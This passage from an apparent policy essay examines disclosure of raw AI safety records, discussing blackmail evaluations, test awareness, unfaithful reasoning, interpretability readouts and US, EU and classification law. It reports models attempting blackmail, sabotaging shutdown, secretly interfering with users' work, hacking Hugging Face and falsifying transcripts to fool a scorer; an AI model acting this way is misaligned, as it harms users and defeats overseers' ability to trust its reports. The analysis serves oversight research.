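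Recognising the test also helped Sonnet 4.5 to pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the blackmail scenario. It never attempted blackmail in those 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers then suppressed internal patterns associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model now mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on spotting the test. But readers of the original transcripts would have seen no sign that it would attempt blackmail in some runs once those patterns were suppressed.

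### Reasoning that leaves things out

Anthropic cautions, citing Chen and colleagues (2025), that what a model writes about its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. A chain of thought can therefore mislead readers about a model's motives, even though it looks like the best available evidence of them. For this reason, the company would not draw firm conclusions from Opus 4's statements about whether it was in a test.

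Anthropic's later paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The researchers applied the tool to runs of the blackmail test in which Claude behaved well. Claude never mentioned being tested in those runs, but the tool produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

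In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool detected suspicion of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced any. It did so on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to study. A reader who finds no mention of a test in a chain of thought therefore can't assume the model took the situation as real.

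Models can also argue for options that conflict with their stated preferences. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected, and in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The word "BUT" stood out in a readout of the model's internal activity just after the forced choice, yet the model hardly ever objected in writing. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a fluent argument for the option the model had rejected.

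Chains of thought can still carry some information about what a model will do. Opus 4, for example, attempted blackmail far more often when it had written that the situation was real. But a single passage of reasoning is poor proof of a motive. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes, which a member of the public with a transcript usually cannot do.

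### False entries and unread pages

Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident contained small falsifications by the agents. This counts only the cases they found. A reader who has only the transcript is unlikely to spot a false entry. A publisher should therefore also release matching logs from systems that the agents could not alter, or at least say whether anyone has checked the transcript against them.

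A raw record can also be too long for people to read in full. A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The software that sorted messages for one of their graphs had trouble telling two categories apart, so they merged them.

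Most people would see only the passages that a journalist or an AI summary picked out. Smaller experiments also rely on automated readers. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and simple text searches to decide which runs in its 2025 tests counted as misbehaviour. Publishing every transcript at least lets others reclassify the runs.

### Words from inside the model

Interpretability outputs are harder still to read. Gurnee and colleagues produced theirs with a method called the Jacobian lens. At each point in a text, each layer of a model holds a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how small changes in those numbers affect the words that the model goes on to produce, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The lens then ranks the words that the current numbers would, on average, lead the model to say:

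word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of numbers, J is the averaged effect, and W converts the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. Because J is an average over many texts, a word can rank highly even if the model never outputs it in the current text.

Just before Sonnet 4.5 began its answer in the blackmail scenario, the list included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". A newspaper could print those five words as proof that an AI had planned to kill someone. Yet the model didn't even attempt blackmail in any of its 180 unaltered runs. The researchers interpret the words as a sign that it was considering coercion. That is plausible, but a model can consider coercion and reject it.

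The list also shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together, a limit Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight". "Murder" might refer to something the model could do, to its own shutdown, or to the kind of story it seemed to be in.

When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, the lens displayed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With 1,000 milligrams, a standard dose, it displayed "safely" and "safe". The model had recognised the overdose, as it should, but a reader who saw "unsafe" and "dangerous" without the user's message could take them as evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

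Labelled features need similar care. For example, activity in the "guilt" feature in the Mythos Preview card doesn't show that the model feels guilty or has done anything wrong. The brain-image studies suggest that words sway readers more than pictures do, so a careless label may do more harm than a confusing graph.

A reassuring readout also doesn't prove that nothing is wrong. The lens can show only concepts that fit into a single token, so a plan with no one-word name might not appear clearly. Even the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic notes that the patterns the lens picks out play no part in most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass those patterns too, and they don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor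 a model.

The output of the tool that writes English sentences is easier to read and therefore easier to trust too much. The tool sometimes invents things, and in one case it wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic looks for themes across the tool's outputs and tries to confirm them by other methods. Readers can use the transcript to catch an invented quotation but not an invented thought. The 16% and 26% figures for unspoken suspicion depend on this tool, so they are better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

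Besides such a readout, a lay reader would need to know what text the model was processing, what it did next, and how the researchers chose that moment from the thousands available. The most useful addition would be the same readout from a case where nothing was wrong, because the comparison helps show whether the words are evidence of a problem. Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its readouts, while a normal model's readouts contained almost none.

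Expert commentary can help as well. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from specialists, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. Anthropic chose the commentators, but readers still get opinions from outside the company.

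### Do written reports do any better?

People who favour disclosure can reply that written reports have most of the same faults and make them harder to spot. Coverage of the blackmail tests supports them. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that all the leading models had behaved similarly and that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%. That rate was the lowest only among the five models Anthropic had highlighted. Among all 16 models, four had rates of 15% or less, and one, Llama 4 Maverick, did not blackmail anyone with the standard prompt. Readers can catch the mistake only because Anthropic also published the full chart.

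Reports can also quote unfaithful reasoning. Their writers may have relied on automated readers or, as in the Hugging Face investigation, changed their wording after a company commented, but people reading the report see only the final text.

The reply is convincing about selection and missing context, but less convincing about false entries and unfaithful reasoning. An investigator with access to a company's systems can compare a transcript with other logs, and a researcher with access to the model can rerun the test with one detail changed. Someone who only downloads the transcript can do neither. A good report can correct faults that the public could not find in the record alone, so it makes sense to publish the report and the record together.

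### What should accompany a release

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, comes close to being a good example of disclosure. It reports tests of models in simulated workplaces and states that the researchers deliberately searched for failures. The researchers chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with its users' work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did. All 240 transcripts from that scenario are online.

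Lynch and colleagues also note that they developed the scenario mainly on two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate in another model might only mean that they had not found the version that would make it misbehave. They consider 20 runs too few to rank the models. By their method for calculating margins of error, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

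Anyone who releases a raw record should publish five things with it:

- Base rates: the number of runs, the number in which the behaviour occurred and the margin of error, with the same figures for a control version of the test. If software did the counting, readers should know how often people checked it and found it wrong.
- The prompt: every instruction, document and tool that the model received, along with any training on similar scenarios. If publishing part of the prompt would be dangerous, a description should take its place.
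- The selection rule: who chose the record, from how many, and for what reason. For an interpretability output, this includes how the researchers chose the layer and the point in the text.
- Failed attempts: the prompts and scenarios that did not produce the behaviour. Anthropic disclosed one when it reported that Llama 4 Maverick attempted blackmail in 12% of runs, but only after a small addition to the prompt. If testers tried 200 scenarios and one worked, readers should hear about the other 199.
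- A statement of what was removed: the kind and amount of material, who decided to cut it, and whether it could change a reader's conclusions. The statement should also identify paraphrases and any entries that the publisher knows or suspects to be false.

A short note would cover much of this for one of the Opus 4 blackmail transcripts: "The people in this test are fictional. We revised the prompt to make misbehaviour more likely and left the model no honest way to avoid being shut down. The model attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs with this prompt, and in none when we removed the threat and the conflict of goals." The publisher would also explain how it chose the transcript and what it cut.

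## Why do companies withhold raw records, and who can force them out?

Companies that refuse to publish raw records tend to cite trade secrets, contracts, users' privacy or the danger of helping attackers. They rarely cite the effort it takes to publish a transcript with its prompt and base rates. Fear of lawsuits and bad headlines may matter as much as the reasons they give, though companies have little to gain from saying so.

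Most of these reasons apply to only part of a record. If a transcript contains a password, the company can black out the password and release the rest. To justify withholding the whole transcript, the company needs a reason that applies to most of the pages, or a good argument that nothing useful would remain after redaction.

### Rivals and trade secrets

Trade secret law protects a company from people who steal or leak its secrets, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing them. A developer that cites trade secrets as its reason for withholding records is therefore making a commercial choice. It has some reason to be cautious, because it can't make information secret again after publishing it.

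In an early draft of New York's AI law, the State Senate defined a trade secret partly by the economic value others could get from it. By that measure, the chain of thought is probably the most sensitive part of a transcript, because rivals can use it to train weaker models to produce similar text, a technique called distillation. When OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024, it named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding their raw chains of thought.

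A few months later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a rival might need very little material. They trained a freely available model on 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, with reasoning written by a Google model. The retrained model outscored o1-preview on competition mathematics. The problems were short and the models are now old, but 1,300 complete transcripts could well be useful to a competitor.

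Rivals could not distill a model from single sentences, so OpenAI's limit of thirty short excerpts in the Hugging Face investigation is hard to defend as a protection against distillation. Distillation is a better reason for withholding a large archive than for cutting any one passage in it. It will also be a weaker reason in three years, when rivals will have stronger models of their own to learn from.

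### Promises to other people

Developers can waive some confidentiality agreements whenever they like, because those agreements mainly protect the developers themselves. These include agreements with third-party evaluators and with staff, although the law protects some staff disclosures regardless. A developer that refuses to let an evaluator publish a transcript therefore can't fairly blame the contract.

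A developer has a better excuse for withholding records when its promise of confidentiality protects somebody else. Business customers often have a contractual right to confidentiality, and test writers may want to keep their tasks private so that future models can't learn the answers. The transcripts of the July attack may also contain code from Hugging Face's private repositories. In each case the developer could ask permission or cut those passages.

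Privacy is a weak reason to withhold most test transcripts, because the people in them are usually invented. The man Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose, for example, was fictional. Conversations with real users are much harder to release safely. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users. It had replaced their names with numbers, but the *New York Times* still identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they tell search engines, so removing names would not be enough. A company has good grounds for withholding whole conversations unless the users agree to publication.

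### Details that would help an attacker

A description of an unrepaired software flaw could help criminals, so a company should withhold it until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days. After that, the company has much less reason to withhold the description, so the risk justifies only a delay. A recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous, so a company can justify removing it permanently.

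Red-team recordings are hard to redact safely. Suppose a tester gets a model to give a dangerous chemical recipe on the ninth attempt. Even with the recipe blacked out, the nine attempts would show other people how to get round the safeguard. The company could reasonably withhold the entire recording until it has fixed the weakness, and then publish the attempts without the recipe.

Each command in a long hacking transcript can be routine, but together they can form a working method that criminals could copy or use to train a model. For records like this, access for vetted outsiders makes more sense than full publication. Some parts of the file are still harmless, such as an agent's remark that it is not authorised to attack Hugging Face, which wouldn't help anyone break in.

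### Evidence for a lawsuit

A court could also use a transcript of an agent breaking into a real company as evidence. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Lawyers will usually advise a company that receives such a letter to say as little as possible.

Fear of liability may lead a company to withhold raw logs, but it doesn't give the company a right to do so. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. A raw log doesn't become privileged because a lawyer reads it. A lawyer's memo about a transcript may qualify for protection, but the transcript itself normally won't, because the company's software recorded it in the ordinary course of testing.

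Publication can also create new liability. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Raw records make it easier to show that a written report is false. This is a strong argument for releasing them, but it probably also discourages companies from doing so.

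### Is candour punished?

Developers can also argue that the company that tests hardest and publishes most gets the worst headlines. Anthropic's blackmail test is the best example, because Claude was the model in the news. Goldman reported that some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic, and she feared that the backlash would make competitors less open. An Anthropic manager had told her that the company hoped to start a "race to the top".

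Keeping quiet doesn't always prevent bad publicity, because outside groups can publish their own findings. In the same article, Goldman reported that days after OpenAI launched a public page of safety results, Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Anthropic kept publishing despite the backlash. Its Opus 4 card ran to 120 pages, and its Mythos Preview card, less than a year later, was twice as long.

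More worryingly, companies may avoid gathering evidence of risk if they expect it to come out. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* warns of this, though it supports much more disclosure. This is hard to check because nobody outside a company can count the tests it decided not to run.

The candour argument is a poor reason for withholding any particular record, because it gets stronger as the record's contents get worse. It better supports a rule requiring every developer to publish, since a company would gain less by staying silent if its rivals had to publish too. The rule would also have to require testing, or companies could easily comply by not testing for problems.

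### What California requires

No such rule exists for raw records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet this second requirement with a system card, and the law does not require transcripts.

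When a developer publishes these documents, it may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The permitted grounds do not include embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or a private contract, although another law may protect a customer's secrets.

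These duties apply only to redactions, so a developer takes on more obligations by publishing a redacted transcript than by leaving the transcript out. A developer that quotes a transcript and blacks out one line must explain the cut and keep the missing words. If it summarizes the transcript instead, it has redacted nothing, so SB 53 doesn't require it to explain the omission or keep the transcript.

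Redwood Research's essay proposes a stricter system in which each company would publish its redaction policy and limit cuts to key intellectual property that has little bearing on risk and to very dangerous information. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would read the original and say publicly whether the cuts had removed important evidence. Under SB 53, the public has to rely on the company's own description of its cuts unless the state's attorney general sues the company, which faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

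Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The initial report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot get these reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, on the grounds that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

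The Hugging Face attack may not have met the definition, though lawyers could argue either side. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside tests designed to produce that deception. OpenAI's agents falsified some transcripts, but apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than the company's staff.

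The AI laws California added in September 2026 do not create a right to see raw records. According to CIO Dive, the governor signed SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and another bill that sets up a registry of AI auditors. SB 813 adds a separate chapter to the state's Government Code (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). These laws may give more outsiders a role in checking companies, but an auditor's verdict is still a written report rather than the raw records.

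### What New York dropped

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was more demanding than the final law. As published by the New York State Senate, it would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep this information for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could also have asked to see the developer's unredacted safety protocol.

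New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one modelled closely on California's law and removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for a framework and transparency report as identical.

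The redaction rules are almost identical too. The version signed in 2025 allowed companies to redact information to protect employee and customer privacy, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The current text, as verified in October on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, no longer lists privacy as a separate ground, so a company would have to cite a law that protects the information.

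New York is stricter about incidents. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. As in California, the reports are exempt from public disclosure. New York's exemption also covers assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models, but it refers to assessments submitted "pursuant to" section 1421, when the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This seems to be a drafting error made in copying California's exemption. A requester could try to use the error to obtain the assessments, though a court would probably disregard it.

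A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may consider further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents. The office could use this power to ask for redacted incident logs without a new statute, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The article doesn't stop a company from publishing its own records, and it refers to exceptions in EU trade secret law for journalism and for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

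A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies, which can often block access just by asserting confidentiality, while regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary". The post seems to misread that phrase, which limits the data that authorities may request. They can request a transcript if they need it to judge whether a developer has complied. The claim that companies can often block access may prove right, but it was a prediction, because the post appeared a year before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

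In practice, the result for the public is much the same as in California. Companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but people outside the office don't see the reports. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to publish summaries of their safety documents, without sensitive commercial information, when the summaries are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

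### Ways to compel disclosure

No statute requires companies to publish raw records, so anyone trying to obtain them against a company's will has to use a more general legal power. Under most of these powers, the records go to an official or a lawyer.

| Route | Who receives the records | Do they become public? |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's subpoena | The attorney general's staff | Usually only if the attorney general uses them in a lawsuit or a settlement requires it |
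| Congressional subpoena | A committee of the House or Senate | If the committee decides to publish them |
| Civil discovery | The other side's lawyers and experts | Mostly no, except for material used openly in court |
| European Commission request | The AI Office | No, as a rule |
| Freedom-of-information request | Whoever asked | Yes, but only if a public body already holds them and no exemption applies |

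### State attorneys general

The states have moved fastest. A coalition of 42 subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, a month before the attack, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The subpoena reportedly asked for product road maps, material on testing and material from safety teams (Hoodline, 2026).

After the attack, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August and asked it to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything on the break-in, the unreleased model and the notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. They did not ask OpenAI to hand any of it over, but they warned that a court could impose penalties for lost evidence if the matter led to a lawsuit. The request was important because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to keep its transcripts, and OpenAI told the outside investigators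 that it had already lost the messages on an earlier board.

Alabama's attorney general went further, announcing a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including requests for all documents on the attack and on the testing that led to it. That would include the transcripts, the alerts of June and July and the staff's messages about them, most of which the outside investigators never saw. OpenAI may black out only legally privileged passages, and must list and explain each one. It must produce any requested documents in its possession, whoever wrote them, so a contract with an evaluator would not let it withhold them.

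The instructions suit office paperwork better than agent logs. They specify a separate image of every page, in folders of no more than 1,000 images, with searchable text. If the 1,300 transcripts average a million tokens each, they would fill nearly two million pages, so the two sides would probably agree on another format.

One of Alabama's requests is for the identity of every OpenAI employee who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those employees could be valuable witnesses, but the request could also discourage people from complaining in writing, because their names might end up in a government file. That could happen even though the coalition that included Alabama had told OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing.

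California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own subpoena of OpenAI on 30 September. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, his inquiry covers Hugging Face as well as other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The week before, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information.

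None of this makes a transcript public. California's public records law exempts the attorney general's investigation files, so a journalist can't use it to get what OpenAI sends Bonta. Records tend to come out if a state sues. When 33 states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, they quoted internal company documents in their complaint. The first public version was heavily redacted, and a mostly unredacted one followed about a month later. The states' lawyers had chosen the quoted passages to support their case, so the passages may not have been representative of Meta's records.

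### Congress after January 2027

Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal force because his party was in the minority. On 3 January 2027, Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate and gain the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Casar would still need a committee to act, and the task prompt he has already requested would be a sensible place for it to start.

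A congressional subpoena is the available power most likely to lead to publication. A committee doesn't have to accept trade secrecy as a reason for refusing, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they publish as part of their legislative work. In April 1998 the House Commerce Committee put about 39,000 tobacco industry documents on the internet after subpoenaing them from companies that had claimed legal privilege. But a committee can also keep records confidential, and it might well do so if they contain working attack methods.

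Enforcement is less certain. Congress can vote to hold a company in contempt for defying a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and in September signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading companies, so his department might be reluctant to prosecute. A committee could instead ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years.

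The new majority may also have other priorities. Hendrix and Jackson are tracking what lawmakers say they will investigate, and their late November entries are mostly about Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Casar's latest entry, on 1 December, is about Google's dealings with schools.

### Civil discovery

Someone who sues an AI company can demand relevant records from it through a process called discovery. Hugging Face would have the clearest case for the July transcripts if it sued. A judge can order OpenAI to produce them even if they contain trade secrets, but will normally restrict who reads them, often to the other side's lawyers and experts. In 1984 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges may forbid the parties from publishing what they learn through discovery.

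Discovery in a lawsuit can force a company to hand over raw records on a large scale. In January 2026, a federal judge in a copyright case upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. A confidentiality order bound the recipients, so the court could require a disclosure that would have been reckless to make to the public.

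Documents filed in court or shown at trial are more open, because judges need a good reason to seal them. Many cases settle before that point, and the terms of a settlement can keep the records private or make them public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies opened a depository of tens of millions of pages to the public. Nobody has yet obtained anything comparable from an AI company.

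### Requests from Brussels

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of the requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

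The Commission's power to request information is wide enough to cover transcripts. It may ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, or for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. After the amendments of summer 2026, the power still appears in the European Commission's *Article 91*, which is based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

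On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, who said the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but these did not give her office the overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

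Her account suggests a weakness in mandatory reporting, because a regulator that receives only incident reports can't easily tell which ones are missing. It would have to examine the logs, or have someone else examine them, to find an incident the company overlooked. The questions Virkkunen described were about numbers, places and models, and she did not mention asking for transcripts.

### Freedom-of-information requests

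Freedom-of-information laws give people a right only to documents that a public body holds. Nobody can use the US Freedom of Information Act to get a transcript from OpenAI or Congress, because the Act covers neither. A request to a federal agency could reach records that a company had shared with it, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. Under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Transcripts that a developer shares voluntarily with CAISI, the American testing body, could easily meet that standard.

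CAISI would find it harder to use the American exemption for commercial information to withhold its own tests of models that anyone can download, because it made those records itself and the models are public. Britain's AISI is part of a government department, so the British freedom-of-information law covers it. That law's exemption for commercial interests is weaker than the American one, since officials must release the information if the public interest in disclosure is at least as great as the interest in secrecy. Both institutes could still refuse on other grounds, including national security.

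## When is safety evidence classified, and how can it be released?

A transcript from a company's own test is normally not classified, however dangerous the behaviour it records. Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, which sets the rules for most American secrets, lets officials classify information only if the US government owns it, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it. OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack don't meet that condition, because OpenAI made them in its own tests. An employee who leaked one might break a contract or trade secret law, but probably not the laws that protect government secrets.

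The word "confidential" causes some confusion because companies use it for anything they keep private, but it is also the name of the lowest of the three levels of classified information, below "secret" and "top secret".

### How a test record becomes classified

The government can classify information only if four conditions are met. It must own or control the information, and an official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* notes that officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need.

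The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The term therefore doesn't cover every company that works closely with the government, and an agency can't classify a developer's log just by asking for a copy.

Most classified test records will come from tests that an agency runs or pays a contractor to run. If National Security Agency (NSA) staff have a model attack a copy of a military network, the government has produced the transcript and can classify it.

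A company can also create a classified record by using classified information in its own test. Suppose an intelligence agency tells a developer's security-cleared staff that foreign hackers are exploiting a software flaw, and the staff check whether their model can exploit it too. Any passage in the test record that reveals the tip is classified. Officials normally mark each paragraph, so they can often release the rest. However, they may also classify a collection of harmless facts that together reveal something new. For example, a full list of the attacks in a government test could show which ones American agencies fear most.

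Nuclear weapons data is the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as it exists, without any official decision. The Act's wording is broad enough to cover a working weapon design that a chatbot writes for a private user.

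The government has occasionally used this power over private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed. Courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to apply the restriction to people who had no access to government secrets.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts tested whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. The tests later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

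A developer can't run this kind of test properly by itself, because it would need to know which answers are correct, and the government keeps that information secret. The grades are as sensitive as the answers. If a model proposes five weapon designs, a reader can't tell which would work until a weapons scientist marks one as correct. NNSA therefore has a good reason to withhold the grades as well as the questions.

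When the tests became public, Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings because of the nature of the work. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it did not publish the results and that NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance.

In August 2025 Anthropic did publish an account of a safeguard that came out of the tests. Its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that Anthropic and NNSA began developing the safeguard after NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude. NNSA gave the company an unclassified list of warning signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the classifier was validated on more than 300 invented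 prompts and that NNSA checked its judgments. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing.

If that figure comes from about 300 prompts, the classifier got about 12 wrong. The figure doesn't show how many of those were weapons questions it missed and how many were innocent questions it flagged. More importantly, it measures the classifier rather than the model. The public knows the dates of the tests, which models NNSA tested and roughly how the classifier works. It has no transcripts and no verdict on whether Claude could have helped someone build a weapon, which was the reason for testing it.

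Still, NNSA could pass on useful information from a classified test without declassifying its transcripts, by writing a separate list that was safe to share. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says the company will share its approach with an industry body so that other developers can copy it. That helps make models safer, but it gives outsiders nothing they could use to check the result.

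### Penalties and secrecy agreements

The Espionage Act of 1917 is older than the modern classification system, and its main provisions refer to information "relating to the national defense". Courts have taken this to mean information that the government holds closely and that could do harm if released. Most classified transcripts of dangerous AI tests would probably qualify. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a leaker wanted to harm the country, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

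| Law | What it forbids | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Giving it to a foreign government, intending or expecting to harm the US or help that government | Life, or the death penalty in some cases |
| Espionage Act, section 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years |
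| Atomic Energy Act, disclosure by anyone | Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to harm the US or help another country | 10 years, or life if that was the aim |
| Atomic Energy Act, disclosure by officials and contractors | Knowingly giving Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | None, but a fine of up to $12,500 |
| Official Secrets Act 1989 (UK) | Unauthorised disclosure of protected kinds of information, usually only if it does damage | 2 years |

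People with a security clearance must sign a secrecy agreement, Standard Form 312, before they see classified information. It binds AI company employees and civil servants equally, and it lasts for life. The government can ask a court to stop a breach and can claim any money the signer makes from one. The form covers only classified information, so it doesn't stop a researcher from discussing a developer's unclassified logs.

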